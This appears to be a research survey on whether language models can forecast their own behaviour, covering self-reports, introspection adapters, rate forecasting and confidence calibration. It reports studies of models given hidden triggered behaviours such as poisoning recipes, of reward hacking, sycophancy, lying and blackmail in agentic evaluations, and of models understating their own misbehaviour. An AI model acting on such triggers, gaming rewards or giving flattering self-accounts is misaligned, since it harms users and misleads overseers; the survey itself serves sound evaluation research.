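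Naphade and colleagues used arbitrary words instead of arbitrary preferences. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions so that the first or second word of its answers would come from a set of 50 randomly generated labels. They then asked questions that it had not seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and allowed it to reply only with one of the 50 labels. They report that the model learned to name the right labels, and they offer this as an explanation of how models come to predict themselves without being taught to. (Their account of the mechanism in larger models rests on other experiments.)

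Since the labels are random, pretraining can't have linked them to the prompts. But a model asked for its first word could name it just by starting its answer. The second-character question in the Fuji example prevents this shortcut, and asking about the second word normally would too. Here, though, the model could reply only with labels, so its usual first word may not have been available. It could then have given the label it had learned to put second only because the first word was ruled out.

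Naphade and colleagues did not compare the model with an outsider who had seen the training examples and could look up the labels. The experiment shows that training on answers can change replies to questions about those answers. It doesn't show whether the model uses a summary, works out a hypothetical answer, or just starts answering.

### Where the reports fail

Models do much worse when the question doesn't suggest the answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many models to have odd habits, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. When asked open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described the habit less than 10% of the time, and the larger models did no better. By contrast, a model choosing between "risk" and "safety" only has to recognise its habit.

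Shenoy and colleagues then trained a single adapter on many models with known habits, so that it would make other models describe theirs. With the adapter, the 14-billion-parameter model described its habits 77% of the time when tested on habits that weren't in the adapter's training. The adapter also made models report habits they didn't have, often ones from the adapter's training. The researchers think it brings out knowledge already in the model, but they don't claim the result is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

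Models find it especially hard to report behaviours that appear only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger was present. It followed the rule almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at saying whether it had such a trigger. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) gave Qwen3-14B several behaviours of this kind, such as poisoning recipes only if they contain fish. They trained a separate reporting adapter for each model, using that model's own training data. Across eight models, including one with nothing hidden, 29% of replies described a behaviour the model did not have, compared with 59% when using Shenoy and colleagues' adapter.

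Kutsyk and Zieliński also took one model at five points while it was learning to answer in French whenever a certain marker appeared, and trained a reporting adapter at each point. At the two earliest points, when the model had learned little or none of the behaviour, at most 8% of the prompts produced a correct report. Once it had mostly learned the behaviour, more than half did. An outsider reading the training data would have said "French" every time, even before the model had learned the behaviour. The reports therefore follow what the model has learned and not just what the data contain, although the test covered one behaviour in one training run, and the model needed an adapter to report it.

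A model's self-reports can also stop matching its behaviour after further training, because a broad self-description can apparently improve more than the behaviour it describes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, which made them harmful in general, and then on the correct answers. On scales from 0 to 1, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 after the wrong answers to 0.43 after the correct ones, while the models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The scales aren't directly comparable, because the researchers scored only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, but the self-ratings fell much further, mainly because the two smaller models stayed harmful. In the 2024 test with Claude's answers,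 GPT-4o's forecasts had also changed with its behaviour, but those forecasts concerned single short answers.

It is also unclear how far results about trained-in tendencies apply to a model's ordinary preferences. *The Quine Test* (2026) had ten models describe their own preferences in up to 2,000 words and gave the descriptions to other models to imitate. On average, the descriptions did not help the other models imitate them. But when a model's preferences came from an explicit policy, its description worked almost as well as the policy. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported some of their ordinary preferences correctly, but they had to give numbers for five named attributes. A model that can choose what to say may write a plausible description of itself that is too vague to predict its choices.

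## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur

When a model forecasts how often it will give way to a user or tell a lie, the percentage it gives is harder to fudge than a written self-description. Blandfort and Pawar tested such forecasts in September 2026, using nine evaluations and twelve model entries from six labs. Six entries were smaller models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once without written reasoning and once with a little.

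### What the models had to forecast

| Evaluation | Behaviour measured | What varies between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Favouring some applicants for loans, jobs or parole | Type of decision, applicant's demographics |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | Task |
| Capability | Answering MMLU questions correctly | Subject |
| Sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | Subject |
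| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | Subject |
| τ² policy | Changing an airline booking against company policy | Task or type of policy |
| τ² transfer | Handing the customer over to a human | Task or type of policy |
| MASK | Asserting something it does not believe | Topic, style of prompt |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | The model's goal, the threat to it |

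The researchers compared fifteen ways of forecasting the rates. Some involve asking the model about itself, some involve asking about other models, and some do not involve querying the model. The researchers chose each method's settings on one part of the data and scored each method once on a frozen test set. They had written down thirteen predictions in advance, of which nine held, one held partly and three failed.

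A method's score is the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations. Even perfect knowledge of a model's tendencies would not give a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. For example, the sycophancy rate for a subject comes from at most 20 questions, so a second measurement would differ slightly.

Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of repeat measurements to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that noise allows. If the two sets of rates in a pair correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.9. They dropped six combinations of model and evaluation because the rates were too noisy, and nine more because the model never showed the behaviour. For instance, GPT-5.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 24 agentic misalignment conditions, so the conditions could not be ranked by rate. The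 other 93 combinations have between 7 and 33 conditions each, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single correlation.

### How much is specific to one model

If every model does well in geography and badly in law, an outsider can forecast any of them from the others, and self-knowledge has nothing to add. The researchers therefore averaged the other models' measured rates in each condition and correlated this average with the target model's rates. With r_pool for that correlation and c for the noise ceiling, they estimate the model-specific share of the variation as

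share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Suppose the other models' average correlates at 0.6 with a model's sycophancy rates, and the ceiling is 0.9. The ratio is 0.67 and its square is 0.44, so the other models account for 44% of the predictable variation, and the remaining 56% is specific to this model.

The share was about 0.04 for capability and 0.10 for reward hacking, so failing to find self-knowledge in those two areas is only weak evidence that it is absent. It was 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for τ² policy, though the τ² policy figure is unreliable because the test set has only seven such conditions. The share is also an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, since a model may have stable quirks that it cannot report.

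### More information, modest gains

In the simplest version, the model receives a description of a situation and predicts how many times out of 100 it would take the action. In the second, it also receives its measured rates in other conditions. In the third, it receives the exact test items one at a time and forecasts its behaviour on each, and the researchers average these forecasts.

| Information provided | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other forecasters |
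|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 with the same record) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of other models' forecasts about themselves) |
| Other models' measured rates | not tested | not tested | 0.53 (simple average) |

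Even when the model was shown the test items, the typical self-forecast reached only 27% of the noise ceiling. In the four evaluations where the model acts as an agent, it was shown only the start of each task, so those forecasts may have failed because long interactions are hard to predict. In the other five, it was shown everything that defined a condition.

The gain seems to come from seeing the items. When Blandfort and Pawar explained how they measured a behaviour but showed no items, forecasts did not improve. On reward hacking, the explanation made forecasts less informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to 0% once the question described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points.

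A model might be able to predict its behaviour but not disclose it. To test this, the researchers used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would show. They estimated rates by comparing its counts with and without the sensitive item. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, these rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Asking the model in which of two situations it would be more likely to act worked better, scoring 0.22 with descriptions alone. But none of the fifteen methods includes that question about AI agents in general, so the 0.22 may also reflect regularities that AI agents share.

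The researchers also tried running each model on similar scenarios written by another model. This was the most expensive method and scored only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 on agentic misalignment. Giving the scenario writer the real prompts lowered the agentic misalignment score to 0.27, because the new scenarios had the same format but seldom the pressure that led to misbehaviour.

### Whose behaviour the forecasts fit

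With the test items in view, the slightly better score for the question about AI agents in general is within the margin of error.

This tie alone does not rule out self-simulation, because a model asked about AI agents in general could work out what it would do itself and report that. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions to remove the word "you", and the scores barely changed. But the model still saw the test item and could work out its own response.

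On capability questions, when a model forecast the scores of another named model, its forecasts fitted its own scores (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Similarly, in experiments from 2024, GPT-4o kept predicting its own answers after it was trained on Llama's.

The other models' 0.35 also can't be compared directly with the model's own 0.24, because it comes from averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of their errors, while the 0.24 comes from one forecaster.

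Comparing each model's forecasts separately with its own behaviour and with every other model's avoids both problems. If a model forecasts by simulating itself, its forecasts should match its own behaviour best, however the question is worded. On the test set, forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the forecaster's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02.

The forecasts seem to come mainly from regularities that models share, because random error cannot easily explain why this advantage is so small. If the forecasts were noisy readings of a model's own tendencies, they would fit other models only to the extent that the models behave alike. The average of the other models' rates correlates at 0.53 with the target's, and a single model's rates would usually correlate less. The fit should therefore have dropped from 0.27 to roughly 0.14 or lower. This calculation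 is rough because similarity varies between evaluations.

A model's own record gave it no special help. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the records than the models the records described, but it may just be a better forecaster. So the researchers also had the six smaller models read one another's records. Their forecasts scored 0.24 when they used their own records and 0.25 when they used another model's.

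### A flattering answer

Asking models about "you" changes their forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models' forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when they were given only a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when they were given the items. On capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, forecasts for themselves were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results.

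The replies suggest that models interpret the two questions differently. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer 0 when asked whether it would give in to a user, but the same model may estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In one case it answered 100, reasoning that such an assistant would "heavily weight the user's confidence".

When a developer has to ask, Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question, with the test items shown, as the best-calibrated form. Its forecasts averaged 2 points below the measured rates, compared with 9 points below for questions about "you". But the typical error was about the same, at 24 points for the general question and 23 for questions about "you", because the general forecasts err in both directions and partly cancel out in the average. When given only a description of reward hacking, models overestimated the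 rate for AI agents by 31 points and underestimated their own by 2. A model's statement that it would not misbehave is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour, but a developer can't rely on the general question for an accurate rate either.

### Stronger models and the signal left over

The stronger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allow a fair comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This interval is too wide to show that the groups are equal, and the researchers had hoped to set a tighter limit on the difference. Across all twelve entries, self-report scores correlated with MMLU accuracy (r = 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

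The best remaining case for self-knowledge is the accuracy a model's forecast adds to a prediction based on other models' measured rates. For example, those rates might imply that a model will give way equally often in law and chemistry, while the model correctly forecasts that it will give way more in law. The partial correlation measuring this added accuracy was 0.04 for direct self-reports, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) for forecasts made with the test items. Most of the added accuracy in the latter came from DiscrimEval and sycophancy.

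This leftover signal may not be self-knowledge. A model that reads an item carefully may notice something that affects AI assistants generally but isn't reflected in this group's average. In a separate analysis of the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers about itself with its answers about AI agents in general. If asking a model about itself brought out self-knowledge, the change in its answers should match how it differs from the other models. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero in all four versions of the test.

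### Training on a record that changes

None of these models had been trained to predict their own behaviour, although such training had made a large difference for short answers in 2024. The researchers therefore also trained models on their own behaviour rates, using the acquiescence gap, an unusual quantity that differs a lot between models. If a model's answers favour resisting being switched off 70% of the time when "yes" means resisting, and 40% of the time when the question is reversed and "no" means resisting, its gap is 30 percentage points. The researchers measured this gap in 151 categories of question and kept 40 for testing.

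Here too, training a model to report its behaviour can change that behaviour. For instance, a gap of 30 points might shrink to 20 while the model is learning to report it as 30. Repeated rounds of measurement and training would settle only at a fixed point, where the record of the model's behaviour is still accurate after the model has been trained on it. Blandfort and Pawar carried out one round.

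| Model | Fit to own gaps before training | Fit to own gaps after training | Fit of trained model to the old gaps | Average change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Gemma comes close to a fixed point. Qwen is the clearest case of a model that partly describes its former self, since its forecasts fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar give Llama as the main example of this, but their figures show that its forecasts fit its new behaviour better. They also claim that smaller changes bring a model closer to a fixed point, but DeepSeek's gap changed least and its forecasts were the least accurate.

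The first column, which shows results before any training, deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Three of the four models forecast their own gaps fairly well, although the gaps barely correlate between models. Regularities shared between the models should not make this possible. But the paper doesn't report whether other models' forecasts fit these gaps equally well, a control it applies everywhere else.

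After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour on DiscrimEval, one of the original evaluations, rose by 0.41. The correlation with other models' average behaviour also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical and so easier for anyone to predict. That leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The other three models had smaller gains on DiscrimEval, and the gains did not carry over consistently to the capability or sycophancy evaluations.

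### Is a rate represented anywhere in the network?

When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict properties of single answers, the skill barely carried over to behaviour rates.

| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Rates from descriptions | Rates from test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
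| Gemma-4-31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

The first column confirms that newer models can learn to predict their own short answers. The researchers report no second model trained on the same answers, so the results don't show whether a model predicts itself better than another model could.

To explain why the two skills seem separate, they suggest that a network represents its answer to a prompt in the forward pass that produces it, so training only has to connect the forecast to information that is already there. How often the model gives way across a whole subject depends on its weights and on many prompts, so no single forward pass represents it. Training can only teach the model to associate a kind of question with a number. They have not tested this hypothesis directly.

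Some of the researchers' own results count against the idea that models represent single answers and that training makes these readable. When models forecast from the test items, they consider one item at a time, and the researchers average the forecasts. Each forecast therefore concerns a response to one prompt, at least in the evaluations without long interactions. If the idea were right, training should have improved these forecasts, but the last column shows no consistent gain.

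Blandfort and Pawar argue that the hard part is allowing for variation between repeated samples. But in 2024, training on only the most likely answers also brought several models' forecasts closer to the probabilities of their short answers. A simpler explanation is that the learning is narrow, so learning to predict the second word of an answer doesn't teach a model to predict whether it will give in to a user. This would not require a separate explanation for rates.

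Memorised associations also don't fully explain what training on rates adds. The trained models forecast their gaps in 40 categories absent from training, though these came from the same collection of questions and may have resembled the others. If a model trained on risky choices can describe itself in one word as risk-seeking, at least some facts about its behaviour across situations are available in a single pass.

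The researchers propose several better tests. One is to show a model all the items in a condition, ask for a single rate, and compare it with the average of the model's forecasts for each item. If the model has difficulty combining items, the single rate should be less accurate than the average. Another is to let the model write its answer to an item before making the forecast. A third is to train a probe to read a model's rates from its activations. The probe would have to recover information specific to the model, because activations also encode a question's subject, such as law, and the subject alone can predict much of the behaviour.

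### Stated and revealed preferences

Other researchers have found closer links between what models say and what they do. They usually compare a model's stated preferences, which it gives in answer to a general question, with its revealed preferences, which they infer from its choices in particular situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes this distinction from economics, where people's stated preferences often differ from their choices. The researchers in these studies treat the model's statement as a forecast, although the model itself does not make one.

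The highest correlations come from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026). For every pair among 72 entities, they asked five models which one has the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a user who had won the lottery asked the models which of the two to donate to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

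These questions require nearly the same judgment, so the agreement shows consistency more than foresight. Models often declined to give donation advice, and they declined more often when the entities ranked low in their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The refusals are more interesting than the agreement because nobody had asked the models to act on those preferences.

The models' preferences had little effect on other tasks. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. Even for the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its most and least preferred entities. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they had little data.

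They controlled for the order of the options and checked that the rankings were not alphabetical. They did not test whether one model's stated preferences predict another model's refusals, even though models may largely agree. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about a related experiment, reports that preferences over outcomes such as lives saved were "generally pretty similar across models". If the same is true of these 72 entities, any of the five models' stated preferences could have predicted the others' refusals.

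Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing control in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*. They ranked 3,302 values for each model from its replies to single questions, then tested four models in longer conversations. They checked, for example, whether a model that favoured "dramatic craft" over "narrative restraint" more strongly than another model also did so in conversation. The rankings predicted such differences for some pairs of models but not for others. This is evidence of stable differences between models, which a generic theory of AI assistants could not predict. But the rankings come from observed behaviour, so a model could have these stable values and be unable to report them.

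The form of the question can also change the result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values with their choices in moral dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick one value from every pair, its stated ranking correlated at about 0.2 with its choices. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" and the researchers excluded those answers.

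When models could also give neutral replies in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near or below zero for many of them, because too few firm choices remained. A high correlation may therefore hold only for comparisons on which a model has a firm view. Mahajan and colleagues also did not compare their results with other models' statements, so even the 0.7 could reflect values that most assistants share.

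Consistent preferences can also fail to motivate better work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly in 51.2% of decided cases, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the task left room for improvement. This null result needs no control for shared preferences, because neither shared nor private preferences had a detectable effect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences fitted to models' answers did not reproduce the outcomes of their choices in games. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's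 own payoff.

Personality questionnaires give similarly weak results. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models gave consistent descriptions of their own traits, but these did not reliably predict their behaviour. This could be because human traits describe AI models poorly, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) instead used 300 statements about habits such as flattery and needless refusal. For four of the five traits it identified, self-reports still did not track behaviour, even after a correction for measurement error.

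Comparing models with one another helps here, because a model can't use generic knowledge of AI assistants to work out whether it is more or less impulsive than another model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models this way, using scenarios built to match the questionnaire statements. The models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked against each other in behaviour.

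*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) objects that such studies usually ask about broad traits and measure behaviour in a separate conversation. It tests narrower questions and also puts the questions and the task in one conversation. The narrower questions are a fair improvement, but results from a shared conversation are harder to interpret, because the model can read its earlier answer and act to match it. Slama and colleagues used separate conversations for this reason.

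## Forecasting whether an answer will be right

Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. A model that would name Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably also predict that its answer will be right, because whatever leads it to write "Sydney" makes "Sydney" look correct. An outside model that knows the capital is Canberra can forecast the error just by guessing that others often make this mistake.

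An outsider can also judge how hard a question is, and hard questions tend to be hard for every model. A model can therefore forecast its own successes well without knowing anything about itself in particular.

### Calibration and ranking

A forecaster is well calibrated if the chances it gives match how often the answers are right. For example, of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being right, 80% are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and results. Binder and colleagues measured a similar error for short answers.

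A separate measure, the AUROC, shows how well the forecasts rank the questions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random forecasts score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model answers five questions and forecasts its chance of being right on each. It forecasts 90%, 80% and 60% for the three it gets right, and 70% and 50% for the two it gets wrong. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher forecast in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The average forecast is 70% and the success rate is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

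The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

| Forecasts for the five questions | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 70% | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| The same forecasts, halved | 35% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
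| Always 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Halving every forecast ruins the calibration but doesn't change the ranking. Forecasting 60% for every answer is perfectly calibrated on these questions but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, because a developer who knows that a model is overconfident can scale its forecasts down.

### Training a model to state whether it knows

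*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al.) added an output to models with up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to give the probability that the model knew the answer to a question. If 20 of a model's 30 sampled answers to a question were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best forecast for that question was two-thirds.

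This definition can count lucky guesses as knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) would be right about three-quarters of the time by picking a whole number at random.

The researchers trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model only on trivia questions and another on four kinds of question. Neither version was trained on the maths word problems in the last row.

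| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped the model rank every other kind of question better than chance, and larger models transferred the skill better. Arithmetic may have been the easiest case because longer numbers are harder for most models, which makes the difficulty visible in the question. Calibration transferred much less well. The version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on other kinds of question, and it gave low forecasts to all the story completions.

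The forecasts also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. The forecast rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had included no such articles. The adjustment is sensible, but any capable reader could make it.

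### Predicting one's own knowledge or another model's

Kadavath and colleagues recognised that their models might have learned how hard questions are in general. They therefore compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. In the trivia test set, A alone answered 650 questions correctly, and B alone answered another 826.

A's average forecast was 46.3% on the questions that only A got right and 40.8% on those that only B got right. B's averages were 40.9% and 47.7%, respectively. If the forecasts measured only general difficulty, both models should have given higher forecasts to the same group, but each gave higher forecasts to the questions that it alone got right. However, each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so it could have learned its strengths from that record, as an outsider with access to it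 could.

The researchers then trained each model on each record separately, so the outsider had the same evidence as the model itself. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran similar tests with newer models. They fine-tuned a forecaster on about 10,000 records of whether a particular model had answered an MMLU question correctly. The forecaster then predicted whether that model would get new questions right, without seeing the answers. The first two rows below come from the 2022 experiment.

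| Model predicted | Other forecaster | AUROC when predicting itself | AUROC of the other forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| B | A | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.756 | 0.714 |

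Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have no consistent advantage over other models in predicting their own correctness. Some models are just better forecasters. For instance, Qwen3-8B is better than Qwen2.5-7B at predicting the correctness of both models.

Averaging the two self-advantages within each pair cancels such general differences in skill. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the self-advantages are −0.032 and 0.042, which average 0.005. The averages for the other pairs, from the top of the table, are 0.013, 0.013 and 0.009. All four averages are positive, which is consistent with a very small self-advantage, but they are very weak evidence for one because Qwen2.5-7B's score for predicting itself differs by 0.011 between two experiments.

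Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead of AUROC. Llama 3 70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model's forecasts, and the similarity between their scores is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

When the forecasters could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them with 84.4% accuracy and Llama with 80.7%. Qwen did better because it is the stronger model on MMLU and more often gets the right answer itself, not because it has more information about Llama.

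The ties may also arise because models often get the same questions right and wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On those questions, a model that predicts its own result also predicts the other's. Using probes on the models' activations, they found no reliable self-advantage across all questions. On only the questions where the two models' results differed, they found a small self-advantage for facts but not for maths.

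They suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a forum report on recent models, also finds that models' ability to assess their own knowledge differs between factual and reasoning questions.

Selecting the questions this way puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, any sign in the outsider's activations that it will succeed leads to the wrong forecast about the other model. The gap is still evidence that activations carry some information specific to a model, because signs of general difficulty would help both forecasters equally. But the gap probably exaggerates how much an outsider misses on ordinary questions.

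### Learning from many models' records

If difficulty is largely shared across models, records of other models' successes should help predict whether a particular model will answer correctly. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. When shown questions without the models' answers, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than forecasters trained only on the model they had to predict.

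In most of their tests, the forecasters could see the answers, so they were judging answers rather than forecasting whether they would be right. In these tests, the general forecaster predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. It also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness better than a forecaster trained on Phi-3-mini's record did (0.876 against 0.853), even though it had never seen that record.

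The general forecaster had seen eight times as many records as each specialised one, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data. But most of the data was about other models, and it still helped. In another test, which showed only the letter of the chosen answer, removing the model's name from the prompts lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the forecaster had learned apparently applied to models in general.

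### Confidence in a wrong answer

A model trained to forecast its own accuracy may learn to report how settled its answer is. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, separate this from accuracy. They define accuracy on a multiple-choice question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. Their measure of consistency depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are. With M options and probabilities p_i, it is

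consistency = 1 + (Σ p_i log p_i) / log M

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88, so a forecast based on consistency would wrongly give a high chance of a right answer.

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to forecast their accuracy before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on held-out topics. After training, forecasts read from the network by a probe had a correlation of 0.73.

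The forecasts tracked consistency more closely than accuracy unless the test questions closely resembled the training questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, they correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On held-out arithmetic, which closely resembled the training questions, they correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models were trained on arithmetic and tested on medicine or general science, their forecasts also tracked consistency more closely.

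The researchers call tracking consistency a first-person form of self-knowledge, because the model uses the state of its own beliefs. They compare tracking accuracy to a third-person view, in which the model learns from its record where it does well, as an observer could. In the terms used for other self-predictions, tracking consistency resembles self-simulation and tracking accuracy resembles a stored self-model. Tracking consistency could also explain why the 2022 forecasts carried over from trivia to other questions, since a model's answers to any question are consistent to some degree.

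But Yax and colleagues did not have one model make forecasts about another. Different models may be unsure about the same questions, in which case one model could predict much of another's consistency too. The results do show a limit to what a model can learn from its own certainty, which may not help it tell true answers from false ones if it is equally certain of both.

### Agents on long tasks

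An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or web search. Its success depends on what happens during those steps, so a forecast made at the start has to cover much more than a single answer.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, although Anthropic's Claude models showed some improvement.

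The researchers then offered models nine jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them, and the model saw the results of the jobs it had accepted. All the models kept forecasting success more than half the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. Its ranking ability had not improved, but it used that ability better by being more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

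Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 longer software tasks. Only four models ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of the model either explored the code before the work began or reviewed the finished solution, and then made the forecast.

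| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after it, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, a forecaster gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the agent would need to know an exact setting name. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a neat solution, but the solution failed.

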